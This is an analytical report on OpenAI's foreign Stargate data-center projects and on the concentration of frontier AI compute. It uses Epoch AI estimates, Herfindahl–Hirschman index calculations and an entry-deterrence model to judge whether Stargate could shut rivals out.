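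- On November 19, 2025, the department authorized exports to G42 itself, up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips. Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, received the same allowance. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements.

Even if G42 put all 35,000 chips it is allowed into Stargate UAE, they would use only a third to a half of the first 200 megawatts. Chips for the rest would need other licenses, such as ones for Oracle.

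The UAE also accepted conditions on who may use the chips. The campus's computing power is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce, and the two governments agreed to strengthen operators' checks on their customers. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

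Approving chips in batches gives the US government leverage after construction has started. If the UAE broke the terms, the Commerce Department could refuse the next batch, although recovering chips already installed would be much harder. A data center that cannot get new generations of chips soon falls behind, so the threat should be effective as long as Nvidia's products are the best available.

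### MGX invests in OpenAI and its rivals

MGX is the Emirati partner in the joint venture announced at the White House. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, founded MGX with G42 in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon, a senior official, chairs both MGX, which is an investor in OpenAI, and G42, which is building OpenAI's site in Abu Dhabi. MGX also owns a minority share of Khazna.

MGX has also invested in OpenAI's competitors. It took part in xAI's $6 billion funding round in December 2024 and was one of the lead investors in Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026. SpaceX absorbed xAI that same month. Unless MGX has sold its shares, it now has an interest in three competing frontier developers.

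MGX also invests in data centers for several customers. In 2024, it founded an infrastructure partnership with Microsoft and the asset manager BlackRock. Nvidia and xAI later joined the partnership, which agreed in October 2025 to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American developer, for about $40 billion. Aligned is not a Stargate company, so the UAE can invest heavily in American data centers without helping OpenAI. MGX is also a partner with the French AI developer Mistral in a planned 1.4-gigawatt campus in France.

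MGX has little reason to help OpenAI keep compute from Anthropic or SpaceX because, unlike a shareholder in OpenAI alone, it has invested in them too and would lose money if they ran short. It also profits from higher demand for AI whichever company leads. Its investments in rivals could still reduce competition, since it may prefer that they avoid price wars and may learn things about one that would be useful to another. There is no public sign that MGX has discouraged price competition or passed information between the companies. Its stakes are minority holdings, mostly of undisclosed size, so its influence is probably small compared with that of Microsoft or SoftBank over OpenAI.

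### Objections to building in the Gulf

The oldest objection is that the technology could reach China. In January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42's links with Chinese companies, including Huawei. The following month G42 said its investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement the American and Emirati governments helped negotiate.

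Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued in June 2025 that critics were exaggerating the risk of smuggling. The chips sit in two-ton racks about eight feet tall, so an inspector can visit a data center and count them. He also warned that if the United States refused to sell, Gulf states would buy from Huawei.

Counting racks works well against smuggling, but it can't show who is using the chips. A Chinese company could rent computing power remotely through an intermediary, and every rack would still be in place. The customer checks therefore matter more than inspections. They should be easiest to enforce where an American company runs the service, as at Stargate UAE, and hardest for the chips G42 controls. Huawei is a less convincing alternative than Sacks suggested, at least in the short term, because it had few advanced chips to spare for export in 2025.

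Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised a different concern in a message to employees that WIRED published in July 2025. He said Anthropic opposed large training clusters in the Middle East because authoritarian governments could use control over AI's supply chain for military advantage or as leverage over democracies. This objection applies even if no chips reach China. A host government can threaten to cut off electricity or seize a building, and its intelligence services may try to copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Amodei said in the same message that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf. He saw this as less dangerous than placing computing power there, because an investor with a small stake gets neither the chips nor the models.

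The matching American investments partly address Amodei's concern. If the UAE helps to pay for a gigawatt in the United States for each gigawatt it builds at home, at most half of the two countries' new capacity will be in the UAE. One gigawatt is also small next to the roughly 18 that OpenAI has under contract in the United States, so the UAE could not force concessions from OpenAI by threatening to withhold it. But the full 5-gigawatt campus would be four times as large as Abilene is today and would give the UAE more leverage.

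Some critics distrust how the administration reached its decision. In September 2025 the New York Times reported that, shortly before the chip agreement, MGX had used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company partly owned by the Trump family, to invest $2 billion in a cryptocurrency exchange. It reported no evidence that either deal was explicitly offered in return for the other. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty just before Trump took office. World Liberty denied any connection with chips. The timing doesn't prove a quid pro quo, but it makes it harder to believe that the licenses were based purely on a technical judgment about security.

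### War near the site

Missiles have become the most immediate danger, though critics paid less attention to that risk in 2025. After the war between the United States and Iran began in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. The attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to The Straits Times. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

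In April Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE could be a target. The video included a map purporting to show the site's location, which had not been public. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had already been attacked by Iran. There is no report that Iran has hit the campus itself.

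*مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب*, in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), reports that state-backed companies kept working on the campus during the war, after taking steps to protect workers when the fighting was at its worst. Emirati officials also began to redesign it. Reuters' sources expected a network of data centers across the country instead of a single campus, with air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and some facilities underground. Officials were considering mountain sites in the north for the most sensitive data, such as military data. The first phase would probably go ahead at its current site, with extra protection.

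G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review. OpenAI reported "good progress". Neither reply rules out a redesign of the later phases.

Splitting up the campus would make it harder to destroy but less useful for training, because links between distant sites are slower and more expensive than links within one building. Inference would be affected much less, because each user's request needs only a few chips. A dispersed network would therefore suit regional cloud services better than developing the next frontier model. The immediate effect on OpenAI is limited because its gigawatt of capacity is not being moved, though this also leaves it near the air base.

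### Norway: Microsoft steps in

OpenAI announced Stargate Norway in July 2025 as its first AI data center project in Europe. The site is near Narvik, north of the Arctic Circle, where hydropower is cheap and plentiful and the cold climate makes cooling easier. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* describes a planned capacity of 230 megawatts, an ambition to add another 290, and a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026.

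The developer was Nscale, a young British company that builds data centers and rents out AI chips. It was to own the site equally with Aker, a Norwegian industrial group. OpenAI called itself an "initial offtaker", an early customer for the site's output, with an option to take more later. Aker and Nscale promised Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority access, and any spare capacity was to go to users elsewhere in northern Europe.

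OpenAI never signed a contract for capacity at Stargate Norway. It wanted about half of the site's 230 megawatts but could not agree on terms with Nscale, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026). In April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent more than 30,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips at the site, in Narvik, for delivery in 2027. Microsoft had already committed $6.2 billion to the site, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026).

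The size of the new deal fits the claim that Microsoft took OpenAI's place. Bernstein's figures for Rubin racks imply that 30,000 chips need about 92 megawatts of IT power, or roughly 118 megawatts for the whole site, which is about half of 230 megawatts.

OpenAI said it was still "moving ahead" in Norway and would get compute there from Microsoft. The change makes financial sense because capacity OpenAI rents at Narvik through Azure counts toward its existing $250 billion commitment to Microsoft, while a contract with Nscale would have been an additional expense. But OpenAI now depends on Microsoft for capacity it had meant to secure for itself, and Microsoft can use the chips for its other customers. Knobloch reports in *Microsoft takes over OpenAI data center in Norway* that a spokesperson told Bloomberg only that OpenAI was still examining an agreement.

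Nscale has absorbed its joint venture with Aker and now manages the project alone, according to Nscale (2026), while Aker remains an Nscale shareholder.

Construction is behind the original schedule. *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the contractor, Hent, had orders for three buildings totalling 100 megawatts and planned to finish them in 2027. The project will therefore almost certainly miss its target of 100,000 chips by the end of 2026. Fenstad still described OpenAI as a customer at Narvik, which could be accurate if OpenAI rents there through Microsoft.

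### The pause in Britain

Stargate UK was much smaller. OpenAI announced it with Nscale and Nvidia in September 2025, two months after signing a memorandum of understanding with the British government. OpenAI planned to start with 8,000 chips at sites in northeast England and possibly expand to 31,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, 31,000 chips would need only about 64 megawatts of IT power. The cluster was never going to train a frontier model. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* presents it as a way to run existing models on British soil, especially for specialist uses "where jurisdiction matters".

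OpenAI paused Stargate UK on April 9, 2026. It said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Press reports took "regulation" to mean the dispute over whether AI developers may train on copyrighted work without permission.

Neither reason seems to fully explain the pause. Copyright rules on training should matter little to a cluster meant for inference. British industrial electricity is expensive, but electricity is a small part of an AI data center's cost. On Bernstein's figures, doubling the price of electricity would raise the combined cost of electricity and depreciation by only about 14%. That could move a project to a cheaper country, but it probably wouldn't stop one that OpenAI badly wanted. Bloomberg linked the pause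 to OpenAI's efforts to limit spending before a stock market listing, which would also help explain its retreat in Norway the following week.

Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* notes that the plan was based on a memorandum with the government. OpenAI could therefore stop without breaking a contract, and it gave no date for resuming.

Google then became the customer for another Nscale data center, in west London, according to a Bloomberg source cited by Knobloch. The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity* treats this deal as part of OpenAI's retreat. But the Stargate sites were in the northeast, so the deal is weak evidence that Google took capacity meant for OpenAI.

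The largest cloud companies have also been selective about Nscale's sites. Microsoft pulled out of one at Loughton, northeast of London, after the date for grid power slipped to the 2030s, according to *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026). *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026) reported that in November Microsoft declined an option to more than double another contract with Nscale. The Narvik site found a replacement quickly, partly because it had power.

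### India, Argentina and later projects

In February 2026, during an AI summit in New Delhi, OpenAI announced a partnership with the Indian conglomerate Tata Group. OpenAI is to be the first customer of HyperVault, the data center business of Tata Consultancy Services, starting with 100 megawatts and an ambition to reach one gigawatt. Tata would own the data center capacity and could rent any capacity OpenAI doesn't use to others. India is one of ChatGPT's largest markets, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to follow through even without government pressure.

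The Argentine plan is more tentative. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a letter of intent with Sur Energy, a local energy company, for a data center of up to 500 megawatts in Patagonia. The partners said the investment could reach $25 billion, or $50 billion per gigawatt, the same rate as in Stargate's original pledge. Sur Energy was to bring in a cloud infrastructure developer, and OpenAI was a potential customer. The project relied on a national program of tax and customs benefits for large investments. The letter of intent doesn't bind either side to build or rent anything, and no construction has been publicly reported.

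In South Korea, OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to explore building data centers with SK Telecom in the southwest and with Samsung companies in Pohang. The president's office said each data center would start at about 20 megawatts. The plans came with preliminary agreements for Korean memory chips, which matter far more to Stargate than the two sites' combined initial capacity of about 40 megawatts. In Australia, the data center company NextDC signed a memorandum with OpenAI in December 2025 for a campus in western Sydney, estimated to cost 7 billion Australian dollars. The project is part of OpenAI for Countries but does not carry the Stargate name.

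### More control for OpenAI, or capacity for others?

The table gives the position at the start of December 2026, or the latest known before then.

| Project | Owner or developer | Announced size | OpenAI's role | Legal basis | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | G42 and Khazna | 1 GW, first 200 MW due in 2026 | Joint operator with Oracle | Company agreement under a government framework | Under construction |
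| Norway | Nscale | 230 MW, possibly 520 MW | Possible user through Microsoft | No contract between OpenAI and Nscale | Under construction, with Microsoft as customer |
| United Kingdom | Nscale | 8,000 chips, possibly 31,000 | Intended user | Memorandum | Paused in April 2026 |
| India | Tata Consultancy Services | 100 MW, possibly 1 GW | First customer | Announced partnership | Not known to be running |
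| Argentina | Sur Energy and a developer | Up to 500 MW | Potential customer | Letter of intent | No known construction |
| South Korea | SK Telecom and Samsung companies | About 20 MW each at first | Partner and intended user | Preliminary agreements | Not known to be running |

At their maximum sizes, these projects would total about 3.2 gigawatts, less than a fifth of what OpenAI has under contract in the United States. The Abu Dhabi project is the only large one known to be under construction in which OpenAI still has a direct role. Its full gigawatt would add about 6% to OpenAI's contracted US capacity.

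The foreign projects have so far done little to extend OpenAI's control over compute. In Norway, OpenAI publicized a site that Microsoft now rents. Nscale's largest customers are now Microsoft, which is OpenAI's main cloud supplier, and Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest competitors. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's share-sale filing lists $103.4 billion of customer commitments, of which up to $88.4 billion, or about 85%, comes from these two customers. Anthropic's part, worth up to $44.6 billion, is for an American site and still lacks committed financing.

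This is good evidence that a developer can change customers before a data center is complete, but weaker evidence that the capacity is open to everyone. The companies that replaced OpenAI or signed with Nscale elsewhere are among the few that can commit billions of dollars. Narvik's original plan included priority access for Norwegian start-ups and researchers, but Nscale did not mention such access when it announced the expanded Microsoft deal. A small AI company may end up renting the same chips from Microsoft, which would set the price.

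OpenAI may gain more from customers than from control of chips. Under OpenAI for Countries, a government introduces ChatGPT into schools, hospitals and offices, and the UAE agreed to make it available nationwide. Once officials have built their services around one company's models, switching to another's becomes difficult. OpenAI can keep that advantage even if someone else owns the data center. It can also offer ChatGPT without building anything, as in Estonia, where it agreed to supply secondary schools but didn't promise a data center.

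The UAE remains the strongest evidence for the view that Stargate extends OpenAI's reach. OpenAI is a named operator there, and its cluster comes first on the campus, so other companies may have to wait. But the campus rules allow other American cloud companies to use the remaining 4 gigawatts, and Microsoft has its own licenses and is expanding with G42 elsewhere in the country. G42 also wants to sell AI services abroad, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), which gives it a reason to seek many customers. An Emirati company owns the buildings and the US government licenses the chips, so OpenAI can expand in Abu Dhabi only as fast as both governments allow.

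## How concentrated is frontier compute, and has Stargate changed that?

A few companies own most AI compute, a few developers use most of the compute that goes into frontier models, and one company, Nvidia, supplies most of the chips. Stargate changed little of this in its first year. OpenAI used a larger share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, but most of its new capacity came from outside the Stargate sites, and its main rivals' combined compute grew almost as fast.

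### Owner, operator, user and maker

The Abilene site's 1.02 million H100-equivalents count toward Nvidia's share of chip supply, Oracle's share of ownership and operation, and OpenAI's share of use.

A developer can train a frontier model on rented chips, so who uses the chips matters most for competition today. Ownership matters more over time, because when a rental contract ends, the owner can rent the chips to someone else or keep them for its own models.

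Computing power can quickly change users without changing owners. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, an older SpaceX site near Memphis. The deal transferred the use of about 280,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 from one frontier developer to another, while SpaceX still owned the chips.

Operators of AI chips usually own them, but not always. Microsoft, for instance, gets some compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers. Epoch AI has the most detailed public data on AI chips, but it estimates shares by maker, owner and user, not by operator.

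### The picture in early 2025

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, is the broadest study from around the time of the White House announcement. They compiled a list of 500 systems from company announcements, supercomputer rankings and web searches. The list includes only systems that, when they started running, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. Companies owned about 80% of the sample's computing power in 2025, up from less than 40% in 2019. The United States had about 75% of the total and China about 15%.

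The sample covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the coverage is uneven. Pilz and colleagues found about half of Meta's computing power but none of Apple's. They published no shares for individual companies because adding one large missing system could change the ranking. The shift to private ownership is too large for these gaps to explain. It may be an underestimate, because companies disclose less than governments do and the sample probably covers them less well.

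National shares have changed little since then. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The methods differ, so China's share may not really have fallen.

The largest systems have grown faster than Pilz and colleagues expected. Colossus 1 led their list with 200,000 chips, and their trend implied that the leading system would reach about a million H100-equivalents in June 2027. Colossus 2 already has nearly 1.5 million.

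### Who owns the chips now

Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 25% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta about 2.3 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Epoch AI calculated that these five companies together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024.

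Epoch AI gets these figures by estimating how many chips each maker has sold, mostly from revenue and average prices, and then dividing them among the buyers. Google's and Amazon's own chips are easy to assign, but Nvidia's are harder because the company tells investors only that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI splits that half among those customers using analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending.

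Oracle's share of Nvidia's data center sales is one of the less certain estimates. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, half as much as Meta spent that year, which would suggest a share of about 6%. Epoch AI raised the estimate to 7–8% because Oracle leases its buildings, so most of its spending goes on computing equipment.

The estimates have other weaknesses. Epoch AI cannot identify the owners of about a fifth of the total. In April 2026 it found it had counted about a million H100-equivalents of Oracle's chips twice, which inflated the world total by around 5% (Epoch AI's changelog). The figures also include chips that buyers have received but not yet installed.

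Epoch AI's separate database of large sites avoids that last problem, because it tracks when buildings come into use. The database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, far more than Pilz and colleagues' sample. In late November, the five largest sites by compute belonged to five different companies, according to Epoch AI:

| Site | Chip owner | H100-equivalents | IT power |
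|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

Google owns more compute than any of these companies but has no site in the top five, so the size of a company's largest site is a poor measure of its total compute. Google's lead may have grown. Broadcom, which supplies its custom chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That equals 40% of the compute Google owned at the end of 2025, though Anthropic was planning to buy some of these chips.

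### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms in a market. Suppose four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%:

- 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Squaring market shares gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among five firms scores 2,000. In their 2023 merger guidelines, American antitrust agencies classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

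For ownership at the end of 2025, dividing each company's holdings by a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents gives:

- Google: 25² = 625
- Microsoft: 17² = 289
- Amazon: 12.5² ≈ 156
- Meta: 11.5² ≈ 132
- Oracle: 5² = 25
- SpaceX, including xAI: 3² = 9
- Total: about 1,240

The other 26% belongs to Chinese companies and owners Epoch AI could not identify. If these owners are all small, they add almost nothing to the index. If each is as large as Oracle, the index rises to about 1,360. If all Chinese companies are counted as one owner with 9%, to allow for smuggled chips, it rises to about 1,400. Ownership concentration is therefore below the threshold on any reasonable assumption about the missing data.

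Chip supply is well above the threshold for a highly concentrated market. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 65% of the total, and Google's own chips made up another 19%. If Amazon, AMD and Huawei split the remainder equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration is about 4,700. The index would be even higher if it were calculated by manufacturer instead of designer, since Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of these chips except Huawei's.

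The index by user depends mainly on which users are counted as part of the market. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the five American developers with the most compute: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). If these five are the whole market, the index was about 2,220 at the end of 2025, compared with about 2,200 a year earlier. Both figures are only slightly above 2,000, the minimum for five firms.

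Other assumptions change the 2025 result as follows:

| Assumption | HHI by user |
|---|---|
| Five developers, central estimates | 2,220 |
| Google DeepMind at the top of its range | 2,450 |
| Microsoft's compute for running OpenAI's models added to OpenAI's | 2,330 |
| A sixth developer with 500,000 H100-equivalents | 1,950 |
| All operating AI compute in the world | At least 330 |

The last row is so low because the five developers used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest goes to selecting advertisements and social media posts, running other companies' models or serving cloud customers. The figure is a minimum because some of those other users are also large. It assumes that chips take three months to install, which means 16 million H100-equivalents were running. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running and the minimum is about 580.

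The five-developer figure is more useful for judging competition at the frontier, because a company's advertising system does not compete with OpenAI's models. But it leaves out Chinese developers, and any market of only five firms scores above 1,800. The small change over 2025 is therefore more informative than the score.

### The developers compared

The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates of the compute each developer used for research, training and inference. The 2024 figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Shares are of the five developers' total, and the ranges are 90% intervals.

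| Developer | End of 2024 | Share | End of 2025 | Range in 2025 | Share | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 26% | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 29% | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 14% | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 17% | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% | 4.0× |
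| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 14% | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% | 3.0× |

The figures for OpenAI are fairly reliable because the company published its total power capacity, which rose from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts a year later. Epoch AI assumes this is IT power and converts it to a number of chips using the mix of models Nvidia was selling. The range for SpaceXAI is the narrowest because SpaceX's filings with regulators describe its sites in detail.

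Anthropic's figure relies partly on a competitor's estimate. In an April 2026 memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, almost three quarters of its own, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI had an interest in making Anthropic look short of compute. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, so OpenAI may have overestimated Anthropic's capacity. The smaller bill could also mean that Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's.

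The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because neither Alphabet nor Meta discloses how much compute its AI lab gets. Alphabet's finance chief said about half of the company's machine learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which serves both outside customers and businesses that use Google's own models. From this and other evidence, Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used 46% of Google's working chips, with a range of 32% to 67%. Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, twice as many as OpenAI. Google could move some of these chips to DeepMind by giving up cloud revenue or other uses, while OpenAI would have to find a company to rent more from.

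Epoch AI does not yet estimate how much compute individual Chinese developers use, so only national totals are available. Pilz and colleagues' sample had 110,000 H100-equivalents in China in March 2025. Adjusting for systems missing from the sample gives between 550,000 and 1.1 million. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute, or a little over a million H100-equivalents, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's central estimate for those is 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies together therefore owned roughly as much compute as OpenAI alone was using, and several developers had to share it. They can also rent chips abroad, which these totals exclude.

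Chinese developers do not seem to have a site comparable to Abilene. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about a tenth of Abilene's computing capacity and 7% of Colossus 2's. Chinese-made chips are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

No equally complete comparison exists for late 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. If they are right, Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI in power capacity. Anthropic's deals support the forecasts. Besides the SpaceX contract, Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google in April, and Amazon aimed to bring one gigawatt of its own chips online for Anthropic during 2026.

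SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents available in mid-2026, excluding the Colossus 1 chips rented to Anthropic. In September it planned to install another 660,000 GPUs by the end of the year, for a total of about 1.44 million in operation, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026). SpaceXAI would not use all of them itself, because Google was to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's GPUs from October for $920 million a month. Even Google, the largest owner of AI compute, was short of it.

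### Operating and contracted compute

OpenAI has a much larger lead in contracts than in working chips. It had about 18 gigawatts under contract in the United States by August 2026, more than nine times the 1.9 gigawatts it was using at the end of 2025. Fortune (2025) put OpenAI's commitments at 30 gigawatts in November 2025. OpenAI forecast the same figure for 2030 in its April memo.

Contract totals exaggerate OpenAI's lead over Google and Meta, which can build their own data centers without signing contracts that would be included in the totals. Google's expansion appears in its chip orders and capital spending. The totals are more useful for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, since both rent almost all their compute. That comparison is still inexact, because some agreements cover only IT power while others cover power for the whole site, and delivery dates run from 2026 into the 2030s.

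OpenAI told investors in the memo that it would reach the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts in 2027 and that Anthropic would have 7 or 8 by the end of that year. If OpenAI reached 12 gigawatts, it would have at least 50% more than Anthropic, compared with 36% more at the end of 2025. But OpenAI wrote the memo before Anthropic's deal with SpaceX.

### Did Stargate raise OpenAI's share?

OpenAI's share of the five developers' compute rose only slightly in 2025, from 26% to 28%, according to Epoch AI's estimates based on OpenAI's power capacity. In Epoch AI's alternative model, based on cloud spending, OpenAI's compute grew from 506,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.64 million a year later, but its share fell from 32% to 27%. Epoch AI prefers the power-based model because it needs fewer assumptions, but the evidence is too weak to say that OpenAI's share rose.

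OpenAI's share of all AI compute sold grew from about 6% to 9% in 2025, as its compute more than quadrupled while the world's stock roughly tripled. Its share of working compute was higher, at around 11% to 15%, because some of the chips sold were not yet running. The other four frontier developers' compute also grew faster than the world total, so the share left for other uses shrank.

Stargate's effect is better measured by the sites built under its name, and of those only Abilene was running. OpenAI now uses the name for its whole compute strategy, so all of this growth could otherwise be credited to Stargate.

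At the end of 2025, Abilene had 206 megawatts of IT power, about 16% of the 1.3 gigawatts OpenAI had added that year. It supplied 255,000 of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Without that capacity or any replacement for it, OpenAI's share of the five developers' total would have been 25%, slightly lower than a year earlier, so Abilene would account for all of OpenAI's small gain. But OpenAI would probably have rented at least some chips elsewhere, which could bring Abilene's effect on its share close to zero. Oracle's chips might also have gone to a competitor, in which case the effect could be more than three percentage points.

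Stargate's effect on ownership was also small. Abilene's chips made up about a quarter of Oracle's compute at the end of 2025. Removing them would cut Oracle's share of the world total from about 5% to 4% and lower the ownership index by roughly 10 points out of 1,240. If Microsoft or Google would otherwise have bought the same chips, Stargate may have made ownership slightly less concentrated, because Oracle was the smallest of the five big owners.

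Abilene grew fourfold in 2026, adding about 764,000 H100-equivalents, but OpenAI probably added much more elsewhere. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times as much as in 2025. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled again, to about 7 million H100-equivalents, Abilene supplied about 15% of the increase. That growth would also have raised OpenAI's share of the world's working compute from about 11% to 17%, since world capacity grew about 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI.

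OpenAI can therefore take a growing share of the world's compute while losing ground to Anthropic, and this is probably what happened in 2026. Nearly six times Abilene's whole-site capacity is due at the larger Stargate sites by the end of 2028, even without Ohio. This could reverse the trend, depending on how much compute OpenAI's rivals add over the same period.

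## Could Stargate shut rivals out?

There is little sign so far that Stargate has kept a competitor from getting compute. It could do so through preemption, which means building capacity early so that rivals find it unprofitable to enter or expand, or through foreclosure, which means denying rivals an input they need or making it more expensive for them. OpenAI is poorly placed to preempt rivals because it rents its compute and does not have enough of it. Foreclosure is more plausible, particularly for memory chips and for electricity at the Ohio campus.

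### How building early can deter a rival

The standard model of preemption comes from the economist Avinash Dixit's *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980). In the model, an established firm (the incumbent) can build capacity before another firm decides whether to enter its market. The building cost is then sunk (the incumbent can't get the money back), so only the running cost affects how much the incumbent decides to produce.

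Suppose the price is 100 minus the total output of both firms. Each unit of output requires capacity that costs 30 to build and 10 to run. The entrant also pays a fixed cost to start, such as for hiring researchers and developing a first model.

If neither firm has built anything, each unit costs both of them 40. Each firm's most profitable output is half of 60 minus the other firm's output, so both make 20 units:

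- Price: 100 − 40 = 60
- Entrant's profit before its fixed cost: 20 × (60 − 40) = 400

Now suppose the incumbent has already built capacity for 40 units. Each unit costs it only 10 more, so its most profitable output rises to half of 90 minus the entrant's output. The entrant still has to pay 40 per unit:

- Incumbent's output: (90 − 10) ÷ 2 = 40
- Entrant's output: (60 − 40) ÷ 2 = 10
- Price: 100 − 50 = 50
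- Entrant's profit before its fixed cost: 10 × (50 − 40) = 100

An entrant with a fixed cost between 100 and 400 enters in the first case but stays out in the second. If its fixed cost is below 100, it enters in both cases. If its fixed cost is above 400, it stays out even if the incumbent builds nothing.

Keeping the entrant out is also worth the expense. With the market to itself, the incumbent sells 40 units at a price of 60 and earns 800 after paying for its capacity. If it can't prevent entry, it earns at most 450, by building capacity for 30 units.

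A promise alone to make 40 units would not deter the entrant. If the incumbent still had to pay for its capacity, it would make only 25 units once the entrant made 10, and the entrant would know this. Building capacity for 50 units wouldn't help either, because the incumbent would make only 40 after entry. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1977 that firms keep idle capacity to deter entrants. Dixit showed that this result relied on a threat the incumbent would have no reason to carry out, as the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* explain.

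### Why the model fits OpenAI badly

Early building deters a rival only if the incumbent is stuck with what it has built. Suppose the incumbent could rent unused capacity to someone else. Using a unit would then cost it the running cost plus the rent it gives up, and it would produce less after entry. In the same example:

| Rent the incumbent could get per unit | Incumbent's output | Entrant's output | Price | Entrant's profit before fixed cost |
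|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 15 (half the building cost) | 30 | 15 | 55 | 225 |
| 30 (all of the building cost) | 20 | 20 | 60 | 400 |

If the incumbent can recover half its building cost, it deters only entrants with fixed costs between 225 and 400, and if it can recover all of the cost, it deters none.

OpenAI falls somewhere between the first and last rows. Its $300 billion contract with Oracle and its 20-year lease in Ohio are large commitments, and if it must pay whether or not it uses the computing power, the money is effectively sunk. But the Oracle contract lasts only about five years, and OpenAI would have to keep replacing aging chips to maintain the threat. OpenAI has also backed out of planned capacity before signing for it, and other companies have taken that capacity, as Microsoft did with 900 megawatts next to the Abilene site. Rivals can reasonably expect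 to rent some of OpenAI's capacity if OpenAI needs less than it planned.

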